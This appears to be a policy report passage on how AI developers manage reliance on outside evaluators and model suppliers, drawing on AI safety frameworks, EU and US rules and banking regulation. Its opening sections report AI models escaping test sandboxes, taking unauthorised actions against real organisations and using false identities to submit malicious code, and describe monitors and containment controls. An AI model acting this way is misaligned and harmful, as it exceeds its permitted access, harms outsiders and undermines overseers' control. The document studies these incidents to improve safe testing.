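It is also unclear whether another evaluator took over Irregular's work. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) names AISI, METR and a firm called Frontier Design as outside testers of Anthropic's November model. The list omits Irregular but may be incomplete, and AISI had already been testing Claude before the incidents. Other customers gave no sign of leaving. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would continue the partnership and that Google said it had worked with Irregular to change the testing process.

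Depending on AISI also carries a political risk. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that in September President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from British testers until American testers had finished. The British government says it has kept its access since then.

### Incidents that didn't involve Irregular

AISI had given the models it was testing internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. In tests that began on 25 July, the models took 19 actions against real people and organisations without AISI's approval. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic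 later judged its model's behaviour severe, including its use of false identities to submit malicious code.

The Hugging Face break-in involved no outside evaluator. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were taking part in an internal evaluation and got around the controls that should have isolated them.

Models reached real systems through a connection that was open by mistake, through one that was open on purpose, and, where there was no connection, by breaking out. A laboratory that had used AISI instead of Irregular, or had run every test itself, could still have had an incident.

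Adding a second evaluator could make an incident more likely. If each evaluator has a 5 percent chance each year of running an environment that lets a model attack someone, the chance that at least one of two independent evaluators does so is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 percent. The second evaluator makes the developer less likely to end up without a test result, but it also adds another environment to secure. Splitting the same number of runs between the two would reduce this extra risk.

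The risk may be smaller at evaluators that do other kinds of testing. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### What evaluators now have to do

Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In August it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

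- The environment should have no internet access by default, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs access, Anthropic and the evaluator work out together whether they can reliably stop a model that strays.
- Before the real runs, the model should try to escape from the environment under close human supervision, and the evaluator should confirm that the task can be solved.
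- Every prompt should set out which targets and actions are allowed. It should give orders, such as "You should not access the internet", and avoid claims like "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.
- A monitor that knows these limits should watch each run as it happens, end it if the model crosses them, and alert a person.

By September, Anthropic was describing these as requirements that partners had to meet.

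Some evidence supports the third practice. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5's persistence suggests that clear instructions won't be enough for every model. Checking that a task can be solved also has a gap, because the task can become unsolvable after it starts. In the January incident, the model broke its own target partway through, and a working way to quit would have been more useful than the check.

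These checks take time, and Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Anthropic wants evaluators to spend a long time on escape attempts before starting an evaluation, but its list does not include longer deadlines.

Irregular said it had disabled the affected test, was expanding its manual review of runs, and would recheck fictional names before each evaluation, since anyone can register a matching website at any time. It also promised a white paper on safe testing. In August, OpenAI promised to review how evaluators should report incidents and how it approves internet access and weaker safeguards in outside tests. AISI tightened its internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests before resuming the riskiest ones. By December, AISI had published results for two newer OpenAI models on its hardest simulated network, according to Infosecurity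 Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

### METR's investigation

Anthropic announced on 9 September that METR would independently investigate all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended. If it began on the day of the announcement, those eight weeks ended on 4 November. METR does not appear to have published any findings.

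Two other pieces of METR's work are easy to confuse with its investigation of the incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on an internal Anthropic report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's November findings on how fast Anthropic is developing AI are also separate from the investigation.

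METR's earlier investigation at OpenAI covered the Hugging Face break-in and produced a 91-page report, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Two of the laboratories that shared Irregular have therefore used METR to investigate their incidents, and one of them also uses it to test new models before release.

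## What do safety frameworks, laws and banking rules require?

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused outside hacking tests in the summer of 2026. A safety framework or law could set out what a developer must do during such a pause, but most of those that govern AI developers address only whether an outside test should happen. Banking rules are a better guide to concentration risk because they assume that suppliers will sometimes fail, although parts of them suit AI evaluation badly.

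### What the developers promise

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The report must include tests of each model's abilities and behaviour, for which Anthropic uses outside testers "as appropriate".

Anthropic must also have an outside organisation review the report itself, but only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls the first condition a very high bar. The threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of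 automation, and looks likely to accelerate further.

METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This doesn't settle whether Anthropic's threshold has been reached, because the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole and compares their progress with the fastest sustained progress that people made without much help from AI. Even if it hasn't been reached, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can ask for an outside review of any risk report.

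The policy has no provision for when Anthropic needs a reviewer but can't find one, and no rule on rotating reviewers or relying on other companies' models. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no well-established organisations for this kind of review, and its criteria narrow the choice further. A reviewer's revenue and reputation shouldn't "depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies". This helps exclude reviewers who have too much to lose by being frank, but it might also exclude a specialist firm that only tests frontier models.

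Anthropic would breach its policy if it had no outside reviewer, but this wouldn't necessarily delay anything. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a risk report before the board receives it. The outside reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and has 30 days to comment, so the review can arrive more than five weeks after the approval. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having the outside review finished before the board's review, but it doesn't promise to.

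About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. Another firm could probably take over this review easily, since it involves comparing records with written commitments and doesn't require a private set of hacking tasks.

Anthropic's security plans come closer to managing suppliers. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to keep an inventory of all the software it used in development and to scan third-party components for known weaknesses. Such an inventory could help a developer find every tool that calls a provider's model. But Anthropic designed it to keep attackers out, and a supplier can still withdraw a secure component.

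The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, calls for outside testing only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants deeper tests. Even then, OpenAI works with outside evaluators only "when available and feasible", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Outside attacks on OpenAI's safeguards also depend on good testers being available. The framework therefore releases OpenAI from the commitment if an evaluator becomes unavailable.

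OpenAI has sometimes asked outside assessors to review its safety tests rather than repeat them. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained them further to see whether an attacker could make them dangerous in areas such as biology or hacking. Repeating that work would have taken a lot of resources, so outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's methods and results instead, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Such reviewers are easier to replace than testers because they don't need their own tasks and computers, but they can only find mistakes in what OpenAI shows them.

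According to Charnock and colleagues, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes external evaluations only "as appropriate", which also lets the company decide whether to use them.

### The European code of practice

Developers that offer their models in the European Union can make a firmer commitment by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models took effect the following month. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, and Appendix 3.5 of that chapter requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them.

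There are two exceptions. A signatory can go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the signatory searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory then has to justify the omission in its report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

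The second exception is a sensible compromise. Without it, a handful of small firms could block a release in Europe if they were all busy. But it suits a developer that can't find an evaluator better than one that suddenly loses its evaluator. Suppose a developer appoints an evaluator in March for a release in June, and the evaluator withdraws two weeks before the release. A call for evaluators lasting 20 business days takes four weeks, so the developer would have to delay the release or argue that its search in March was enough.

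A developer could also design a search to fail. If it offers only three days' access to a model and a small fee, it may get no applicants and qualify for the exception. To detect this, the AI Office would have to read the terms the developer offered as well as the result of the search.

The code is stricter than OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the code and California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI says this document covers external expert input and incident response, among other subjects. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal duties that go beyond its policy, so a gap in the policy doesn't prove that Anthropic has no plan.

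### American state laws

Illinois's SB 315 (2026) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A developer could meet this requirement by stating that it seldom uses third parties. But the law also requires each developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of its compliance, according to Charnock and colleagues.

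A developer that lost its auditor late in the year could therefore break the law even if its models were safe. An auditor should be easier to replace than an evaluator who tests models' hacking ability, because the auditor checks compliance and doesn't have to measure what a model can do. The provision requires only one auditor and doesn't bar a developer from hiring the same one every year.

Two California bills from 2025 focused on who checks AI systems. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report an auditor's misconduct. Neither bill became law that year.

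Official approval could help new evaluators prove their competence, but it could also reduce the number of available evaluators at first. If a state requires approval from January and has approved only two organisations by then, every developer there has to choose between those two.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the arrangement.

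Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Basu (2026) describes its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, though the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards.

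A company can satisfy the third commitment with a single auditor, and all six companies could choose the same one. The board committee will receive the auditor's reports, so it would be well placed to notice if the company couldn't manage without that auditor, but none of the four commitments requires it to check.

The signatories accepted that turning these steps into law may make sense. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November, proposing legislation on testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Such a law would increase demand for the same few evaluators, making rules for replacing them more important.

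### Should developers have to change auditors?

Neither the European code nor the accord limits how long a developer can use one evaluator, but financial law sets similar limits for auditors. In the European Union, listed companies generally have to change audit firms after ten years, although countries can allow longer. In the United States, a company can keep the same firm, but the partner who leads the audit has to change every five years. Both rules are meant to prevent an auditor from becoming too comfortable with a client.

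Forcing AI developers to change evaluators would work badly for now. A developer that had to drop its only specialist in biological weapons would end an overly familiar relationship but also lose the test. The American approach of rotating people within a firm seems more practical, because METR could send different people to Anthropic every few years and keep its tasks and records. That would reduce the risk of the two organizations becoming too close, but it wouldn't reduce concentration, since Anthropic would still depend on METR.

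*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends several other protections, including standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor and a waiting period before staff can move between auditors and developers. It also suggests that auditors form consortia when no single auditor has all the expertise an audit needs. Losing one member of a consortium might be less disruptive if another member knows enough about that member's work to continue it.

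### NIST's voluntary advice on suppliers

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) deals with outside suppliers more directly. NIST published it in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Its GOVERN 6 section covers third-party software, data and other supply chain issues. Under GOVERN 6.1, organisations should have policies on third-party risks, including infringement of a third party's intellectual property. Under GOVERN 6.2, they should have contingency processes in case high-risk third-party data or AI systems fail.

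Those two sentences leave nearly everything to the reader, but NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI adds practical suggestions. It advises organisations to:

- keep lists of approved providers and of third parties that have access to the organisation's content
- look for over-reliance on outside data and identify fallbacks
- test the fallbacks, which may include doing the work by hand
- review contracts to avoid arbitrary termination of critical services.

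The last suggestion would have been useful to Cursor, whose contract let OpenAI leave after a change of owner. The small developer could apply the third suggestion by having staff grade a sample of answers before it needs them to do so. The advice is voluntary and concerns AI systems and data that an organisation buys. An evaluator supplies neither, so a developer would itself have to extend the reasoning to evaluators.

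### Two questions that regulators ask

Shelby divides the rules for AI into two kinds. Rules on trustworthiness, such as the AI Act and the NIST framework, cover whether a system is safe, fair and well documented. Rules on operational resilience cover whether a service can continue if something it depends on fails. A bank could therefore use a model that is accurate, fair and properly supervised, and still be unable to serve its customers if the provider withdraws the model.

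Different departments often handle the two kinds of rule. Shelby describes firms whose AI committee assesses a model for fairness while the team that keeps services running never adds the model to its own list. The same thing could happen at an AI developer if the safety team picks the judge and the engineering team plans for outages.

His division is slightly too simple, since NIST's advice on fallbacks is clearly about resilience. But the division explains why the AI texts contain so little about losing a tester compared with the quality of tests.

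### How European banks prepare to leave a supplier

DORA, the EU's law on technology risk at financial firms, has applied since January 2025. Shelby points out that an AI system that supports a financial service counts as information and communication technology under DORA, so all of the law's rules apply to it. Articles 28 and 29 cover a bank's relationship with a supplier, from choosing it to leaving it.

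The bank must keep a register of all its technology service contracts and mark the ones that support a critical or important function. In the official template, the bank records how hard each important supplier would be to replace, whether it has an exit plan, whether it could do the work itself, and whether it has identified an alternative. The bank reports on its new contracts at least once a year, and its supervisor can ask for the whole register.

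If the small developer kept such a register, its entry for the judge would show that every release depends on the judge, that replacing it takes six weeks, and that nobody has checked an alternative. The entry might take an hour to write. The register would also list the cyber evaluator, even though the evaluator costs little and supplies no software that runs in the product.

Before signing a contract, the bank must determine whether the service would support a critical or important function, investigate the supplier and check for conflicts of interest. If the function is important, Article 29 also requires it to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the contract would increase its reliance on one supplier or connected group. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as splitting the work among several suppliers. It must also consider its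 suppliers' suppliers, because two unconnected firms may rent the same provider's model.

DORA allows a bank to depend on one supplier. A multi-vendor strategy is optional, and a bank may decide that one excellent provider is better than two mediocre ones. The assessment is useful mainly because it takes place before the bank signs, when it has the most bargaining power.

The bank also needs an exit strategy for services that support important functions, covering a supplier's failure, a decline in quality and the end of the contract. The bank must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking its legal duties or giving its customers a worse service. It has to identify alternatives and plan how to move the work and data to another supplier or back in-house. Article 30 requires the contract to include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

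A contractual transition period would have given Windsurf more than five days. It would not have helped much with Claude Fable 5, because a contract can't oblige a provider to defy a government order. British banking supervisors similarly expect banks to prepare for both a planned departure and a "stressed exit", where the supplier has failed or become insolvent. A developer that has prepared only for a model's scheduled retirement has covered only the planned departure, which is the easier case.

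DORA also requires banks to test their exit plans sufficiently and review them periodically, but it lets each bank choose the method. The simplest test is a meeting in which staff talk through the plan. A better one moves some real work to the replacement and measures how long the switch takes. For an AI developer, such a test could show that a standby judge expected to take over in 2 weeks needs 5.

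### Supervising the supplier itself

A bank's own plans can't address the risk of hundreds of banks sharing one supplier, so European financial authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They can demand information, inspect its premises, recommend changes and fine it for refusing to cooperate. The supplier can reject a recommendation but must give its reasons. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using the supplier.

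The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. It also included Accenture, which Anthropic has since hired as an evaluator. Accenture was listed for its technology services to banks, so European supervisors have no particular reason to look at how it tests Claude.

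Britain created a similar regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury can designate a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then supervise the services that the supplier sells to financial firms. Their joint rules, which took effect in January 2025, require a designated supplier to:

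- map the people, technology and other suppliers that its services need
- test how it would cope with severe but plausible disruption
- report serious incidents to the regulators and the affected firms
- plan for an orderly end to its services
- assess its own compliance every year.

The regulators can also order a supplier to act, which European authorities mostly can't do. Banks remain responsible for their own arrangements, so a bank still needs an exit plan even if its supplier is designated.

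The British Treasury appears not to have designated any AI provider by the middle of 2026. In July, Shelby wrote that commentators expected its choices to include major AI and cloud companies. If it did designate a model provider, AI developers would benefit only indirectly. A provider that fixes a weakness in its servers to protect banks makes those servers more reliable for everyone, but the British rules wouldn't stop it from cutting off a competitor with five days' notice.

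### Where the banking model fits badly

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic chose METR, is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, and could decide to work with fewer of them next year.

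DORA's exit plans depend on the bank being able to find another supplier. A bank that leaves one cloud company can often buy much the same computing and storage from another, even if the move takes a year. A developer that loses its specialist in biological weapons may find no equivalent, because there are so few evaluators. The "alternative supplier" entry in its register would then be blank, however carefully it planned. Bringing the work in-house wouldn't solve the problem, because the test was meant to be independent of the developer.

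Banking rules also aim above all to keep services running, because customers can't wait to make payments. A developer that loses an evaluator can usually postpone a release, which may cost a good deal of money but is a safe fallback that a bank doesn't have. Postponing a release gives less protection if the developer already uses the model internally, because the risk continues while it looks for a replacement evaluator.

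The banking approach fits outside judges, monitors and coding agents much better. Like a bank, a developer can list them, compare alternatives before signing a contract and practice switching to another provider. The only thing missing would be a supervisor to review the list and ask about missing information.

The table compares how the main texts deal with dependence on suppliers. "Exit testing" means rehearsing a move to a replacement or fallback.

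| Text | Status | Inventory | Concentration | Exit plan | Exit testing | Supplier oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Law for EU financial firms | Register of technology contracts | Assessed before important contracts | Required for important functions | Required | Authorities oversee critical suppliers |
| British financial rules | Binding rules and supervisors' expectations | Map of what each important service needs | Treasury can designate critical suppliers | Expected for material outsourcing | Expected | Regulators supervise designated suppliers |
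| NIST framework and 2024 supplement | Voluntary | Suggested | Over-reliance on outside data | Contingency processes and fallbacks | Suggested | None |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary route to meeting the AI Act | None | None | Only an exception when no evaluator can be found | None | Qualifications for evaluators |
| Anthropic's policy | Voluntary | None for suppliers | None | None | None | Criteria for choosing reviewers |
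| White House accord | Voluntary | None | None | None | None | None |

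## How can a developer manage the dependence?

A developer can adopt the useful parts of the banking rules without waiting for a law. The small developer in this example depends on a coding model, a model judge and a single cyber evaluator. Its figures are illustrative, and a real company should replace them with its own.

### Recording the dependencies

For each dependency, the developer needs a named member of staff who has to act if the supplier fails. The developer also needs to record which version it relies on. For a model used as a judge, that includes the snapshot, the prompt, the reasoning setting and the cloud host. For an outside evaluator, it includes the set of tasks and whether the model was tested with its usual refusals.

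| Job | Owner | Version on record | What depends on it | Exit time today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | Head of engineering | An alias | Most software work | 1 week |
| Model judge | Head of safety | May snapshot, seventh version of the prompt | Every release | 6 weeks |
| Cyber evaluator | Head of safety | 40 tasks, last revised in March | Every release | 16 weeks |

A developer can find most dependencies by checking invoices and API keys, but these may not show whose model a reseller uses. If the engineers' code editor and the judge run on the same provider's model, both would stop working if the provider withdrew it, and the developer would have to find two replacements at once.

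*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings state the model version and safety settings they assume, and lapse when those change. The small developer can attach similar conditions to its entries. The judge's entry might lapse if the provider retires the snapshot, if staff rewrite the prompt, or if the developer's product starts answering in a new language. In the last case the judge hasn't changed, but nobody has checked how well it grades answers in that language.

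### Ranking them by harm and exit time

Losing the coding model would slow the engineers down and cost perhaps $15,000 a week. A delayed release costs $50,000 a week. Multiplying these weekly costs by the exit times gives the cost of an unprepared switch: $15,000 for the coding model, $300,000 for the judge and $800,000 for the evaluator.

This ranking covers only the developer's own costs. The evaluator would rank last if the developer released the model untested, and a judge that became too lenient without anyone noticing would rank low because it doesn't delay anything. The developer should therefore rank harm to outsiders separately, and treat a supplier as important if it ranks high on either list. A rating of low, medium or high is precise enough for harm, since nobody can put a credible price on an undetected hacking ability.

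### Setting a maximum tolerable interruption

The next step is to decide how long the developer could do without each supplier. No established standard appears to set these limits for AI developers, so the developer has to base them on its own schedule. The small developer releases a model every twelve weeks with two weeks of slack, so it can do without a judge for two weeks. It also allows two weeks for the coding model, because engineers can write urgent repairs by hand. It allows four weeks for the evaluator, because a longer delay would disrupt work on the next release.

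The coding model's exit time of one week is within its limit. The judge's exit time exceeds its limit by four weeks and the evaluator's by twelve, so those two need preparation.

The developer should set the limits while nothing is wrong, because a team with a finished model and an announced launch date will find it easy to argue for different ones. The limits should also cover errors, counting from when the grades go wrong, which may be long before anyone notices. Suppose the developer uses its judge between releases to steer training, checks it against stored answers every two weeks, and needs a week to fix a problem. Bad grades could then affect training for three weeks, a week over the limit. Checking weekly would cut that to two weeks.

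### Choosing a response

The developer can accept a risk, prepare a fallback, use two suppliers in parallel, or do the work itself.

Acceptance is reasonable for the coding model. The only preparation worth making is to open an account with another provider, which costs almost nothing.

A prepared fallback for the judge that cuts the exit time to one week is worth about $25,000 a year by the standby rule, assuming a 10 percent chance of sudden loss. Running two judges in parallel on every answer would take too much staff time. If they disagreed on 3 percent of the answers, people would have 600 to read before each release. Running the second judge on a random 2,000 answers would leave only 60 to read, and would regularly test whether the fallback still works. The developer could instead run an open-weight judge on its own machines, which no provider could withdraw. But if that took a quarter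 of a $200,000-a-year engineer's time, it would cost $50,000 a year, twice what the fallback is worth.

The developer can't bring the evaluator's work in-house without losing the independence it is paying for, but it can sign a contract with a second firm in advance and agree on how that firm would get secure access. If this arrangement cut the exit time from 16 weeks to 6, it would be worth up to $50,000 a year at the same 10 percent chance of loss. Six weeks is still over the four-week limit, so the developer also needs a rule for releases that fall in the gap.

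### Measuring a fallback by its capability gap

A firm can also use the benchmark comparison that Hudson proposed for financial firms in July 2026 to choose a fallback. The firm limits how far the fallback's score may be from its current model's, then picks the best model from another provider within that limit. It uses scores for the relevant type of work, such as "Working with Computers".

Suppose the small developer's coding model scores 66 on that type of work, and models from three other providers score 64, 61 and 54. If the developer accepts a drop of up to 6 points, the first two qualify. It can record the gap for each as the expected drop in score from switching, and update the record when a new model changes the gap.

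The 2-point gap to the best candidate may mean very little, though. Hudson's ratings count only which model did better on each benchmark, so winning by 0.1 percentage points has the same effect as winning by 20. Adding new models and benchmarks also typically moves an established model's rating by up to 2 points. Many of the underlying results come from the providers, and Hudson didn't verify them.

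Averages cause more trouble when a developer is choosing a model to judge. One candidate might score 60 on judging quality and 60 on checking compliance with rules, while another scores 75 and 45. Both average 60, but the second would probably be a poor safety judge, so Hudson advises looking at the separate scores. The gap between models' scores also leaves out price, and two models with similar scores may run on the same cloud. The developer still has to test the candidates on its own prompts.

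Hudson notes that a bank can't run even that trial until the new provider has passed checks on security, data handling and the company itself. A small developer has less paperwork, but the provider may block its new account if it suddenly sends 20,000 questions about poisons and malware, which can look like misuse. Getting written permission beforehand is probably the easiest way to prepare.

### Rehearsing the switch

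A developer can rehearse losing access to its main judge. On a quiet day, the head of safety turns off that access and asks the team to regrade the last release with the fallback. The rehearsal ends when the team has a score it would trust for a release decision.

The plan allows seven days, but the rehearsal takes nine. An expired API key delays the start by a day. The 20,000 answers come to 30 million tokens, and the provider limits the new account to 10,000 tokens a minute, so grading takes 3,000 minutes, or about two days. Staff then spend six days reading disagreements and setting a new limit. Nine days is within the two-week tolerance, but the developer now knows to raise the account's token limit and train a second reader.

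Rehearsing with an evaluator is harder because each test costs money and involves an unreleased model. The second firm could instead run five of its tasks on a model the developer has already released. This would test the contract, the secure connection and the reporting without giving anyone early access.

The developer should repeat these steps after each major update, but it has to be selective about which updates count as major. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading laboratories average about two months between model releases. A developer whose judge and fallback come from two such laboratories could face twelve updates a year. At three days each, the checks would take 36 working days, which is more than the fallback is worth. If the developer uses snapshots, it needs to recheck only when it adopts a new version or a provider forces one on it. A change of owner or a new contract should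 also prompt a review, even if the model is the same.

### Contract terms that matter

Rehearsals shorten the exit, but the contract determines how much warning the developer gets. The small developer should ask for:

- Notice of changes and retirement. Eight weeks would cover the judge's unprepared exit time of six. The notice should apply to filters, routing and serving software as well as new weights.
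- Continued access for safety testing. For six months after the contract ends, the developer could still run the old model to rescore stored answers, though not for ordinary work. Anthropic promised OpenAI access for safety evaluations in 2025, but only in a statement to the press.
- Protection after a change of ownership. If a sale lets the provider end the contract, the notice should still be as long as the exit time. The developer needs its own right to leave, in case a competitor buys its evaluator.
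- Rights to test data and transcripts, including how long each side keeps them.
- Incident notification within 48 hours, even if the supplier doesn't yet know the cause.

A company with thirty staff can't rewrite a large provider's standard terms, but some of those terms help it. Under OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, customers keep ownership of what they send to the model. OpenAI's *Business terms* also assign them the output and treat their content as confidential. A judge model's past grades would therefore belong to the developer, which should save its own copies because it may not be able to retrieve them after the account closes.

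OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. Anything an evaluator produces by using an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information, and the evaluator needs written approval to publish it. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the results. But an evaluator is still in a weak position if it needs the client's permission to publish a bad result.

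The excerpts list several exceptions to confidentiality, including one for information that is already public, but none for warning another client about a shared fault. Irregular did alert its other clients in July 2026, so such terms may not always prevent a warning. Still, a contract should explicitly allow an evaluator to warn others about a fault in its own test environment.

The small developer has more room to negotiate with its evaluator than with a model provider, and could offer the evaluator better terms. SecureBio's published principles let developers identify confidential business information for redaction but do not allow them to conceal unfavourable findings. SecureBio also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Such principles protect readers only if the contract is consistent with them, and SecureBio is one of the Anthropic evaluators that need approval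 to publish.

The developer and the evaluator both have good reasons to want control of the transcripts. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own transcripts. But a transcript of a hacking test reveals the task, and a developer could train its next model on it. SecureBio avoids this problem by reporting only summary statistics and keeping some tasks entirely private. One compromise is for the evaluator to store the transcripts for three years and search them whenever the developer asks. The developer would then have to trust the evaluator's search, so the contract should also let an independent investigator read the transcripts after an incident.

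### When the evaluator is unavailable before a release

Suppose the cyber evaluator suspends testing two weeks before a release because of a security incident and expects to resume in about ten weeks. The developer could wait, switch to the second firm, or rely on its own tests with a wider safety margin.

| Option | Delay to release | Cost of delay | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 weeks, perhaps more | $400,000 | The return date may slip |
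| Substitute | 4 weeks | $200,000 | Results are hard to compare with earlier ones |
| Internal tests | None, if staff start at once | None | No independence and less expertise |

The substitute takes six weeks, two of which pass before the planned release date. It is the best choice if it can test properly in that time. If it can't, it should be free to report that it has too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to treat this as a valid finding, so that developers can't pass by withholding information. The developer should treat such a report as a missing test.

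How well internal tests can replace an outside evaluator depends on why the developer used one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says outside assessments can confirm a developer's own results, add independence, and supply expertise. The Forum is an industry body of AI developers. A large laboratory with its own hacking team may lose mainly the confirmation and independence if it loses its evaluator. The small developer hired its evaluator because nobody on the staff could build a realistic test, so its internal results will be much weaker evidence.

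Past results can help a developer choose a margin for error in its internal tests. Suppose its safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model solves half of the evaluator's tasks. On the last three models, the evaluator got scores of 22, 31 and 38 percent, while the developer's staff got 14, 16 and 27 percent using public tasks. The internal scores were therefore 8, 15 and 11 points too low. A margin of 20 points would cover the largest gap, so the developer would lower its internal limit from 50 percent to 30. It could release a model that scored 24 percent internally, but would have to wait if the score were 36.

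Three past models provide little evidence, and a margin works only if the test underestimates every model by roughly the same amount. If the public tasks include nothing on cloud systems and the new model is unusually good at attacking them, even a 20-point margin could be too small. An outside reviewer could look for gaps like this by reading the test plan and some transcripts, which takes less time than running a new test.

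Relying on internal tests is also safer if the developer can reverse a release. If it serves the model over its own API, it can withdraw the model later or offer it first to a few known customers. Because a developer can't recall published weights, it should always wait for the outside test before publishing them.

### A clause for the safety framework

The developer should settle these choices before it needs them. A short clause could read:

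> If a required outside evaluator becomes unavailable before a release, the head of safety recommends whether to wait, use a substitute or rely on internal tests, and the board decides. Nobody with a bonus tied to the release may vote. The company may rely on internal tests only if the model scores at least 20 points below the usual limit, an outside reviewer has checked the method and a sample of transcripts, and the company can withdraw the model after release. Otherwise the company waits or uses a substitute. On the day of release, the company publishes the name of the missing evaluator, the reason for its absence, the internal results, the reviewer's opinion and any dissent on the board. If no outside evaluator completes the test within 90 days, the company withdraws the model.

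The 90-day limit exists because a temporary exception could easily become permanent. Once the model is on sale, the developer has little reason to hurry the missing test unless it risks losing the product. The clause would be harder to apply in a company where nearly everyone owns shares and so gains from an early release, so at least one board member without a large stake should have to agree to the exception.

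When publishing results, the developer could adapt *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard developed with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results affected decisions. It currently focuses on chemical and biological benchmarks, so a developer reporting a hacking test would have to change some details.

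Nobody outside the company could force it to follow the clause, but if the clause were published, readers could count the 90 days themselves and notice a breach.

### The case for several evaluators

A second evaluator can catch the first one's mistakes and take over when it is unavailable. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues expect private organisations to play a key role when improving the science behind a test requires several independent groups to repeat it. *Frontier AI Auditing* favours a broad pool of auditors, partly to avoid a single point of failure.

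Every additional evaluator is another place from which an unreleased model could leak. The developer can limit this risk by controlling when and where the evaluator has access. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that evaluators can build some tests without access to the model they will later examine. A second firm could therefore prepare its tasks on public models and use the unreleased one only for the final run, though this wouldn't work for methods that need adjusting to each model. The firm could also work on the developer's own servers, which would keep the model's weights in one place.

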